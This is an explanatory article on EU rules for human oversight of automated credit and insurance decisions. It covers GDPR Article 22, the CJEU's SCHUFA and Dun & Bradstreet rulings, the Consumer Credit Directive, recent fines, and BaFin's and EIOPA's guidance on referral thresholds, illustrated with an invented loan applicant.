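# Human oversight requirements for AI decision-making in European financial services

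## How an automated financial decision is made and where people come in

In European financial regulation, human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, correct and stop the computer systems that banks, insurers and investment firms use to make or prepare decisions. Lenders use these systems to judge whether applicants will repay, insurers to set premiums, payment firms to flag suspicious transfers, and trading firms to place orders. The duty to keep people involved comes from several laws and a larger body of supervisory guidance. How much involvement they require depends mostly on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

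A lender can automate the whole decision on a consumer loan, and the outcome matters a good deal to the applicant.

### One loan application

Take an invented applicant, Anna, who goes online and asks an invented lender for €10,000, to be repaid in monthly instalments.

The work on her case began long before she applied. The lender, or a firm it hired, took the records of past loans, marked which borrowers had defaulted, and fitted a statistical model to them. The usual technique, according to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), which reports a study by Germany's financial supervisor, is logistic regression. In its standard form it looks like this:

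ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually one year. The x's are facts about the applicant, such as income or existing debts, and the b's are weights fitted to past loans. A weight of 0.7 on "missed a payment in the past year" roughly doubles the odds of default. Anyone with access to the model can see from the weights what drives the result, so BaFin regards the technique as transparent in principle.

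At this stage, people choose the past loans, the type of model, and the characteristics the model may use. German banks, for example, had stopped using residence and origin as inputs by the time of BaFin's study. Each of these choices affects every later applicant.

Anna then enters her income, rent and debts, and the lender adds information from a credit agency. In Germany this is often Schufa, whose score reflects things like whether someone repaid earlier loans and how many accounts and credit cards they hold. Software checks her identity, and the model turns the data into a probability of default or a credit score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Suppose Anna's income and debts alone would give a 3% probability of default, but a missed payment in the agency's file raises it to just under 6%.

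To turn that number into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, the point at which the system's decision changes. Say the lender earns €600 on this loan if Anna repays and loses €6,000 if she defaults. It breaks even where (1 − p) × 600 = p × 6,000, at a default probability of about 9%. Managers may well set the cut-off lower, because they distrust the model a little or expect a recession. They have to use their own judgement, because the right cut-off can't be calculated from the statistics. Our lender approves below 5%, refuses above 9%, and sends everything in between to a person, which is called a referral.

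So Anna's file goes to a credit officer. He asks about the missed payment, learns that a phone company had billed her twice and later withdrawn the claim, corrects the record and approves the loan. If her probability had been 10%, the system would have refused her within minutes, and a person would have looked at her case only if she complained.

Complaints can reveal mistakes that a lender's monitoring misses. The lender monitors its model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but defaults take months to appear and occur only among people who got a loan. If the system wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the repayment data will not show it. Unless the lender re-examines a sample of its refusals, a complaint may be the only way it learns of the mistake.

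People can last intervene once the model is in use. If defaults run well above the forecast, or applicants start to differ from the borrowers in the training data, the lender can refit the model, move the cut-off or suspend automated approvals. Some firms set a stopping rule in advance, which halts the process if results cross a fixed limit and keeps it halted until someone has examined the model.

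### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Regulators and engineers use two rather similar phrases for the ways in which people take part.

With a human in the loop, a person takes part in individual decisions before they take effect. German building finance worked this way when BaFin studied it. Even where a bank answered an online applicant within minutes, employees verified the data and the value of the property.

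With a human on the loop, the system decides alone while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a lender's software might grant instalment loans around the clock while a risk officer with the authority to suspend lending watches approval rates and arrears on a dashboard.

Under full automation, the software can approve a small loan and pay it out without anyone checking the decision or watching for problems. People still design the model and may review it once a year, but they have no part in its daily running.

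In the automated instalment lending that BaFin looked at, employees mostly had no role unless the client was new. For new clients, they might document the credit rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract. An employee who only copies out the system's answer seems to add little. This matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

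The form of human involvement can also vary within one lender. Anna's lender automates the easy approvals and clear refusals and puts a person in the loop for the cases in between. To an applicant, a human on the loop looks the same as full automation, because nobody has read her file in either case.

### What automation gains and what it risks

Automation lets customers apply at any hour and get an answer within minutes, and a small loan can be paid out almost immediately by instant payment. The bank saves on staff costs and applies one standard to everybody, whereas two loan officers may disagree about the same file.

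*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors and their national counterparts held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The banks said AI had made risk assessment more accurate, lowered default rates and given them room to lend to more people. But they had trouble putting a financial figure on any of these benefits, a problem ECB inspectors had also found at other banks. I would be wary of the larger claims until someone can put a figure on them.

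*Big data and artificial intelligence*, a set of principles BaFin published in 2021, identifies three features of modern algorithms that create risks. The algorithms are complex, which makes their results hard to understand and check. Firms recalibrate them at short intervals as new data arrives, which blurs the line between adjusting a model and testing it. They are also highly automated and make large numbers of decisions quickly.

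A highly automated process can repeat a single error across many applications, with the same speed and consistency that made automation attractive. Software that mistakes monthly income for annual income wrongs every applicant who fills in that form until somebody notices, whereas a loan officer who misreads a payslip affects only one.

Lenders have not adopted the three features to the same extent. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks in the workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, because the banks wanted their models to stay stable and auditable. This fits the position in Germany, where BaFin's *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning* asks firms to justify frequent retraining thoroughly. The workshop banks had gone further with complexity. They mainly used models built from decision trees, which can be much harder to interpret than a list of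 weights, and a few seemed unable to explain fully how some of their models reached a result.

A model trained on past lending can also reproduce old prejudices. BaFin's 2023 study found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by gender, and the banks had since revised them. But a model can still contain information about gender after that variable is removed, because supervisory law requires lenders to consider a borrower's economic circumstances, and income and assets correlate with gender, residence and origin.

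Adding a person does not automatically fix these problems. BaFin warns that the strong performance of these methods can lead users to trust them blindly. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### How far banks have gone

BaFin's lending study from July 2023 is now dated, but it is more informative about who actually decides on a loan than most later surveys. BaFin combined its own data on Germany's smaller banks with information from banking associations, IT providers and credit agencies.

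The German financial regulator, BaFin, found partly and fully automated lending in retail business that banks did not class as "risk-relevant". Each bank sets that threshold itself under BaFin's Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk), mainly according to its size and strategy. Some banks had fully automated their instalment loans, though BaFin did not say how many. BaFin found no full automation in building finance and had not expected any, because the rules require expert appraisal of the property. Corporate loans above the threshold required a second vote, and employees had to document their assessment of the risk, though they could use automated ratings to do so. Banks did not tell customers when machine learning was processing their applications.

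*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*, a September 2025 factsheet from the European Banking Authority (EBA), reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. These figures cover AI use broadly, including credit scoring but also tasks such as preparing meeting minutes. The factsheet also reports that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, in consumer-facing processes. Common uses there include fraud alerts and help for call-centre staff.

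For 2026, iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a speech by Pedro Machado of the ECB, puts the figure at over 85% for the large banks under ECB supervision. The two figures cover different groups of banks, so they do not show that adoption has fallen. The EBA's June *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) describes banks as accelerating their adoption and investing more. In its autumn report, the EBA stressed that the benefits would depend on sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

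Far fewer banks seem to use AI to score borrowers. Ten of the 13 workshop banks did, and ECB Banking Supervision says they represent about 67% of the large banks reporting such use in production. That implies roughly 15 banks in total, compared with about 110 large banks that supplied data for 2024.

Neither adoption rate measures what share of loan decisions a person sees. Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank could therefore decide every instalment loan by logistic regression, with no person involved, and report no AI in its credit scoring. Another bank could be counted in the 92% just for using AI to summarise documents.

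### Where the duties come from

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most general source of human oversight requirements because it covers any firm that processes personal data. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects on people. Data protection authorities, not financial supervisors, enforce the GDPR.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, meaning whether the consumer can and will repay. It also gives consumers a right to human intervention when that assessment involves automated processing of their data.

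The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Banking and market rules mostly predate the current interest in AI. They require banks to manage the risks of their models and investment firms to control their trading algorithms, whatever the technology.

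Five public bodies are involved in daily supervision under these laws. The EBA drafts common rules for banks and tries to make national supervisors' practices consistent, but it does not generally supervise individual banks.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) plays the same part for insurers and pension funds.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) does so for investment firms and securities markets. ESMA, the EBA and EIOPA make up the European Supervisory Authorities.

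The ECB, besides setting interest rates, directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which it calls significant institutions.

BaFin supervises Germany's smaller banks, its insurers and its securities firms.

The documents these bodies publish differ in legal force. An EU regulation such as the GDPR or the AI Act binds firms directly, and a directive binds them through the national laws that implement it. In supervisory guidance, an authority explains how it reads those laws and what its inspectors will look for. When one of the three European authorities issues guidelines, national supervisors must state whether they will comply and, if not, why. Firms must make every effort to follow the guidelines.

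BaFin's 2021 principles are even less binding. BaFin presented them as preliminary ideas for minimum requirements, which firms could already use as guidance, and said that stricter existing rules take precedence. Ignoring guidance can still have legal consequences when the guidance rests on a statute. MaRisk, which requires the second vote on larger corporate loans, sets out what section 25a of the German Banking Act demands of a bank's risk management, so a bank that ignores MaRisk may be found to have broken the Act.

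## When a decision may be fully automated and when a customer can demand a person

Anna, the hypothetical applicant, got to speak to a credit officer because her estimated probability of default fell between her lender's two cut-offs. If it had been above 9%, the lender would have refused her using software alone. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the lender may do that and what Anna can demand if it does.

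Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a prohibition, so a firm can break Article 22 even if no customer invokes it.

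### What counts as a solely automated decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Approvals presumably count as well as refusals, since they create a contract, although few people complain about them.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to evade it by paying someone to click "confirm" under every refusal and claiming that a person had decided. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in joint guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, under which human involvement must be more than token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who only copies the system's rating into a contract would probably not meet this standard. The guidelines do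 not bind courts, but the CJEU has relied on them.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so loan refusals are a clear case. Smaller matters are harder to classify. A ten-minute hold on a card payment by fraud software probably falls outside Article 22, but closing the customer's account is probably covered.

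### The three exceptions

A firm may still fully automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Lenders would mostly like to rely on the contract, but full automation must then be "necessary". On a strict reading it never is, because a person can decide any loan application, while on a loose reading it is necessary whenever a lender sells instant credit, because no credit officer can answer within seconds. The authorities' guidelines fall between the two. They require the firm to show that no less intrusive method would work as well, but accept that a very large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. A lender with 5,000 applications a day therefore has a better argument for full automation than one with 20.

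The exception for decisions authorised by law suits fraud checks, which the preamble mentions. The authorising law must itself protect the customer, and the CJEU has held that member states cannot use such a law to set aside the GDPR's other requirements.

Consent to automated decisions is of limited use to lenders because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. An applicant who must consent to get any loan at all has little choice. The consent is more likely to be valid if the lender also offers a slower route through a credit officer.

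A firm that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, the CJEU requires that law to grant at least the same rights.

Stricter limits apply to data about health, ethnic origin and other sensitive matters. A firm can base a fully automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This matters most to life insurers, who set prices partly by the applicant's health.

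### When the credit agency's score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a loan to a German applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency Schufa. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong.

Schufa told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

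The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Nobody disputed that Schufa produced the score automatically. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU also argued that any other answer would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank for the reasoning behind her score, but the bank generally doesn't have it. Schufa does have it, but would not have to give it to her, because it would not have made a decision. Two firms could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

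Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, pointed out that the argument that a score is a decision depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding. One odd consequence is that the same score can be a decision when Schufa sends it to a bank with a rigid threshold, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other things. Schufa cannot tell which it is from its own calculations, and the CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals counts as "strongly". This is awkward for credit agencies, but it seems better than a rule under which the only firm that knows the reasons never has to give them.

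The ruling meant that Schufa's scoring was lawful only under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could provide one, but it had serious doubts about that section because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left the question to the Wiesbaden court but noted that Schufa would have no legal basis if the section was incompatible with EU law.

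### What a firm has to explain

OQ wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When CK asked the agency to explain, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation did not fit the refusal.

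An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had explained too little. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

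The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, because they cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of their data it used. The court found that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

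A firm has this duty even if its model is complicated. This is a problem for the few banks in the ECB's workshops that seemed unable to explain their own models fully.

The CJEU suggested that one acceptable way to explain a decision is to tell customers how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. Such an explanation is easy to follow, but customers cannot check it. This matters because an explanation can be wrong, as the agency's first account of CK's score seems to have been. The CJEU required the agency to explain the difference between the score it had shown her and the one behind the refusal.

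A firm that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

So CK may never see the formula, but someone independent can check it for her. The dispute was about a €10 phone contract, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer.

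### The newer rights to a person

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender can try to avoid it by arguing that a person was involved in a loan decision. That argument is much less useful under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, because its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part.

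The consumer can then request human intervention from the lender. The directive defines this to include a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The lender must also let the consumer express a point of view and, if the consumer asks, review both the assessment and the loan decision.

Article 18(9) helps consumers who don't know they have these rights. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so, mention the right to a human assessment and explain how to contest the decision. This would change practice at German banks, which BaFin found were not telling customers these things.

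Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025, and lenders must follow them from 20 November 2026. France issued its implementing ordinance in September 2025. If a country is late, applicants there must rely on Article 22, because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender.

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives customers a further right when financial services are sold at a distance, for example through a website or an app. If the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advisers (programs that give investment advice), the customer can ask to deal with a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. This helps someone who doesn't understand a product, but it does not entitle anyone to a review of a refusal.

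| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Directive (EU) 2023/2673 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, under the contract or consent exception | A consumer creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A distance sale of a financial service in which the firm uses online tools |
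| What the customer can demand | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision | An explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | Contact with a person before the contract, and in justified cases after it |
| In application since | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 19 June 2026 |

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of its own for some high-risk systems.

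### One refusal, step by step

Suppose Anna applies in December 2026, and the credit agency has recorded the phone company's double bill as two missed payments. In her lender's model, each missed payment roughly doubles her odds of default, so her probability of default rises from 3% to about 11%. This is above the 9% cut-off, so the software rejects her application.

When refusing the application, the firm has to tell the customer that the assessment relied on automated processing, that they can have a person review it, and how to contest it.

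Anna asks why the lender refused her. The lender could write, "The credit agency's file shows two missed payments. With one, a credit officer would have considered your application, and with none, we would have approved it." Anna would then know what to dispute. Sending her the regression formula from the previous section would not satisfy the CJEU. She can also ask both the lender and the agency for a copy of the data they hold on her, and require them to correct any errors.

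She could also demand an explanation of her score from Schufa if the lender refused everyone below a certain score. Here the lender feeds individual Schufa entries into its own model, so the decision is the lender's and only the lender has to explain it.

Anna then asks for a review and sends in the phone company's letter withdrawing the claim. The reviewer has to start with the data, because running the model again on the same file would give 11% again. He reads the letter, finds out whether the entries are correct, and considers anything else Anna tells him about her finances. The authorities' guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all relevant data, including what the customer adds, by someone with the authority to change the outcome. Without the two entries, Anna's probability falls back to 3%, and the reviewer approves the loan.

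If he had only glanced at the 11% and signed the refusal, the lender would not have reviewed the decision. Anna's right to contest it would mean little if someone could just read her the same number. The lender also could not defend itself by having an officer sign every refusal in advance. Under the GDPR, a decision with only a token signature is still solely automated, and under the Consumer Credit Directive, Anna has a right to a review even if the officer was genuinely involved.

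The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a signature in 2023, in a case outside finance described in the news report *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. It maintained that its staff had been involved, but the judges found their part little more than symbolic.

None of this gives Anna a right to the loan. If the missed payments had been real and her income low, a reviewer who looked at everything would usually have to confirm the refusal, because the Consumer Credit Directive allows lending only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay.

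Automation bias may also make it hard for a lender to get a genuine second opinion from its staff.

### Fines and orders

Data protection authorities have started to enforce these rules against financial firms, so far mainly over poor explanations.

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000, the largest in the cases described here, against a financial company that it did not name. According to the commissioner's interim review, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them enough information. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen adds that the company answered with boilerplate.

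The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. The company accepted the fine, which made up almost two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines the Hamburg authority had imposed by then in 2025.

Two years earlier, in May 2023, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case over an automated refusal of a credit card, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Germany*. The offence was again a lack of transparency. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Kamp as saying that companies must justify automated decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner".

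These are not large sums for a bank. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating customers' rights. The Hamburg fine is about 2.5% of that €20 million.

An order to change the process can hurt a firm more than a fine. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025. An energy supplier had rejected a customer based on the agency's automated score, and the privacy group noyb had complained on the customer's behalf. The authority followed the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, treated calculating and transmitting the score as an automated decision, and found that KSV1870 had broken Article 22. Unlike the two German fines, this decision concerned the automation itself. The authority immediately restricted the processing and ordered both companies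 to disclose more information.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the opening of Article 22, a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a rule that firms may take such decisions only where the contract, legal or consent exception applies. The contract exception would apply even if the firm could have reached the decision by other means.

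The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces a recital, or explanatory passage, that gives the reasoning. According to the recital, the fact that a decision "could also be taken by a human" would not prevent a firm from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive.

The argument for the change is legal certainty. If "necessary" is read strictly, the contract exception almost never applies in lending, because a person could decide every application. Under the change, lenders that already grant instalment loans automatically would know whether the exception covers them, and customers would keep their right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

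EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that a looser necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. At present, a lender has to explain why it leaves people out of the decision, but under the proposed wording it might only have to explain why it needs a decision, which is true of every loan. The right to a later review would make up for some of this, but only for customers who complain. EDRi (2026) also objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This objection seems weaker, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still prohibits it everywhere else.

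Another part of the package could make complaining harder. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who studied the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute, warn that firms could refuse to give people their data if those people want it as evidence in a dispute. A refused borrower who asks for an explanation may well be preparing a dispute. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have chosen narrower wording. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the firm receiving a request would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

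The member states seem reluctant to accept the change to Article 22 itself. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted in March that the change appeared to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Lewis Silkin's summary lists an amendment to Article 22 among the GDPR changes in that position. Summaries leave things out, but both suggest that the agreed position also omits the change.

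It could still return. The European Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed to the GDPR and related privacy rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the Council will begin only once Parliament has agreed a position. The current Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text.

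Even if the Commission's wording were restored, Anna would keep her right to an explanation and a review, because the Consumer Credit Directive grants it separately. The change would matter more to people the directive does not cover, such as someone applying for life insurance or, like CK, a phone contract.

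## Supervisory principles for deciding how much to automate

An applicant can demand a review after a lender refuses them credit, but neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive specifies which applications a credit officer should read before the lender issues a decision. Referring too few applications to officers lets errors through, while referring too many means paying officers to confirm what the software already decided.

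Financial supervisors that have published guidance on how much to automate broadly agree that people should be more involved when more is at stake. They differ on which stakes matter, and none specifies what share of cases a person should review.

### BaFin's rule

The principles BaFin published in 2021 are the most practical of these texts. Under the heading "Putting the human in the loop", BaFin expects employees to be sufficiently involved in interpreting and using an algorithm's results. How much involvement is sufficient depends on the process's risks and how critical it is to the firm. The involvement must also bring a real benefit, so employees cannot merely approve every result.

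The last condition rules out the easiest way of complying, which is to have someone approve every decision without properly reviewing it. An officer who confirms 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to review the file. BaFin's example of effective involvement is a process that runs automatically and sends only unusual results to a person. BaFin therefore uses "in the loop" rather loosely, since most decisions in such a process go out without anyone reading them.

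The test applies to the process, not to each individual decision. One €10,000 loan doesn't affect a bank's survival, but software that decides 10,000 such loans a month may well be critical.

The principles are preliminary guidance. BaFin called them "but a milestone" when it published them in June 2021, and said it hoped to stimulate discussion at European level. It also announced a separate paper with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, on machine learning in the models that banks and insurers use for solvency purposes. BaFin does not seem to have revised the principles since, though it has published other work on algorithms, such as its 2023 lending study.

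A firm cannot ask BaFin to confirm in advance that it has automated the right amount. Consumer advocates, politicians and industry representatives had called for such approvals, but BaFin (2020) replied that reviewing algorithms on a large scale was not feasible and had no legal basis. Apart from special cases such as the models that determine a bank's capital requirements, it examines algorithms where it sees a risk, and it looks at the whole decision process. It also wants to avoid holding algorithms to stricter standards than people doing the same work unless this is necessary.

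### Three thresholds

BaFin suggests that firms decide in advance, based on risk, which results need closer approval. It gives the example of a process with three thresholds, where the degree of human involvement depends on how far a result departs from "the applicable standard", which the firm has to choose itself.

Suppose Anna's lender replaces its logistic regression with a model built from decision trees, but keeps running the regression as a benchmark. For each applicant, the lender measures the gap between the two models' estimates of the probability of default. The limits below are invented.

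If the old and new models' estimates differ by more than 2 percentage points, a credit officer has to approve the loan personally in an otherwise automatic process. For example, the new model might put an applicant at 3% and the old one at 6%. The officer reads the file and decides which estimate is more plausible.

If the gap exceeds 5 points, the officer may approve only after checking the input data for anomalies such as outliers. He may find, for example, that the applicant entered her annual salary of €36,000 as her monthly income.

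Under the stopping rule, if the gap exceeds 15 points, the lender interrupts the process and examines the model, which it may then recalibrate or replace. It can approve the loan only after that examination and after correcting the result if necessary.

The sequence is sensible because it starts with the explanation that is cheapest to check. An odd result may come from an unusual applicant, bad data or a faulty model, and a firm would waste a lot of money if it examined the model every time someone mistyped a salary.

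BaFin does not specify whether one result beyond the last threshold should halt all lending or only that application. A rule that halts all lending over one unusual application would be expensive, and it could miss the more dangerous fault, which causes moderate errors in hundreds of applications but no extreme ones. A lender could address both problems by adding a count to the rule, for instance by halting the process on any day when more than 1% of applications cross the 5-point limit.

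Thresholds like these catch only results that look abnormal. If the old regression undervalued applicants from certain districts and the new model learned to do the same, the gap between their results would be small and no officer would see the files. BaFin also wants firms to re-examine a model at regular intervals and after a systematic change in the input data, an economic shock or a change in the law.

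### Time to reverse a decision and a plan for stoppages

For processes that are critical to the firm, BaFin considers it useful to set a period in which people can still intervene and reverse a decision, but it does not suggest how long. A sensible limit depends on when the decision becomes hard to undo, which for a loan is when the money leaves the bank. If a lender approves applications at night and pays out the loans by instant payment, an officer who arrives at eight in the morning can only try to get the money back. The lender could hold loans above a certain size until noon, but it would lose some of the speed for which it automated the process.

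A lender has longer to reverse a wrong refusal, at least in principle, but the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time it does.

A firm also needs a way to keep operating after it switches off an algorithm. BaFin expects firms to have contingency measures at least for critical applications, and to use them, for example, when a threshold is crossed. It describes a motor insurer that adjusts premiums according to how people drive, using data such as speed and GPS location. If a system failure interrupts the data, the insurer must be able to switch to another recording system or give customers a general discount until the failure is over.

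Whether a stopping rule works depends heavily on the contingency plan. If managers know that halting the model means halting the business, they will be tempted to raise the threshold or explain away the result. They have much less reason to hesitate if the lender can go back to its old regression model the same afternoon.

### Using disagreement to choose the cases

Two of BaFin's cases show how a firm can find the decisions that deserve a person's time.

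In the first, a bank uses an established method based on figures to rate companies by their likelihood of default. A machine-learning process then searches the companies' annual reports for keywords relevant to their credit rating. This process uses random forests, which combine many randomly generated decision trees. The bank normally merges the two results into a final rating. If they differ significantly, a credit analyst decides.

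The analyst compares the machine-learning result with an independent expert assessment, and for this BaFin requires that she can see which keywords the software used and how they affected the rating. For example, the software might mark down a company with healthy figures because "litigation" appears 40 times in its report. She can discount the word if the company is a law firm, but if it makes medical implants, she should probably find out who is suing it. If she saw only the two ratings, she would have little basis for choosing between them.

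The other case concerns sanctions screening, where firms compare customer and payment data with lists of people and countries under sanctions or embargoes. Two compliance employees used to check the data independently, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. An algorithm now does the work of one of the first two, while the other still checks the data and the third still handles disagreements. BaFin accepts this as effective human involvement because an independent human assessment remains, even though one person's job has been fully automated. The firm can use the saved time to examine disputed cases.

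The arrangement depends on the algorithm and the employee making independent judgments. Suppose each misses 5% of true matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same match in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), and the third employee sees nearly all the rest. If the employee looks at the algorithm's answer first and tends to follow it, the share that both miss can rise towards 5%. The firm should therefore hide the algorithm's result until the employee has recorded her own. Even then, both may miss a match if the name is misspelled in the payment data.

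People can have a lighter role where decisions are easier to adjust later. In BaFin's fund management case, an algorithm rates shares, and the portfolio manager puts the highest-rated ones into the fund. The manager reviews the fund's composition every quarter and can change the weight of the strategies behind the ratings to soften short-term market effects. This arrangement is closer to having a human on the loop.

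### EIOPA's two steps for insurers

BaFin's principles focus on the firm's own critical processes, while EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* gives much more space to the customer. The Opinion, which EIOPA addressed to national supervisors in August 2025, sets no new requirements. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It therefore excludes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but covers most car and home insurance pricing, and much of claims handling and fraud detection.

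An insurer should begin by assessing the impact of each system. EIOPA's criteria concerning customers include how many people the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, how sensitive the data are, how far the system acts on its own, and whether it could discriminate. The insurer should also ask whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, meaning people's access to basic financial services. The criteria concerning the insurer are business continuity, its financial position, its legal obligations and its reputation. The assessment can be short where the likely impact is minimal.

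The insurer then chooses measures in proportion to that impact. For example, a motor insurer might use one system to sort incoming e-mails by department and another to set premiums for 400,000 drivers from location data. If the first system misdirects an e-mail, a colleague forwards it. The law requires the drivers to have cover, so they cannot go without it if every insurer quotes them an excessive price. Under EIOPA's criteria, the e-mail system needs very little human oversight, while the pricing system needs a good deal.

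The European actuaries' association (AAE, 2025) supports the approach and describes the insurer's own characteristics and the effect on customers as its two dimensions. The distinction is useful because a small insurer with a simple business can still do serious harm to a few thousand vulnerable customers.

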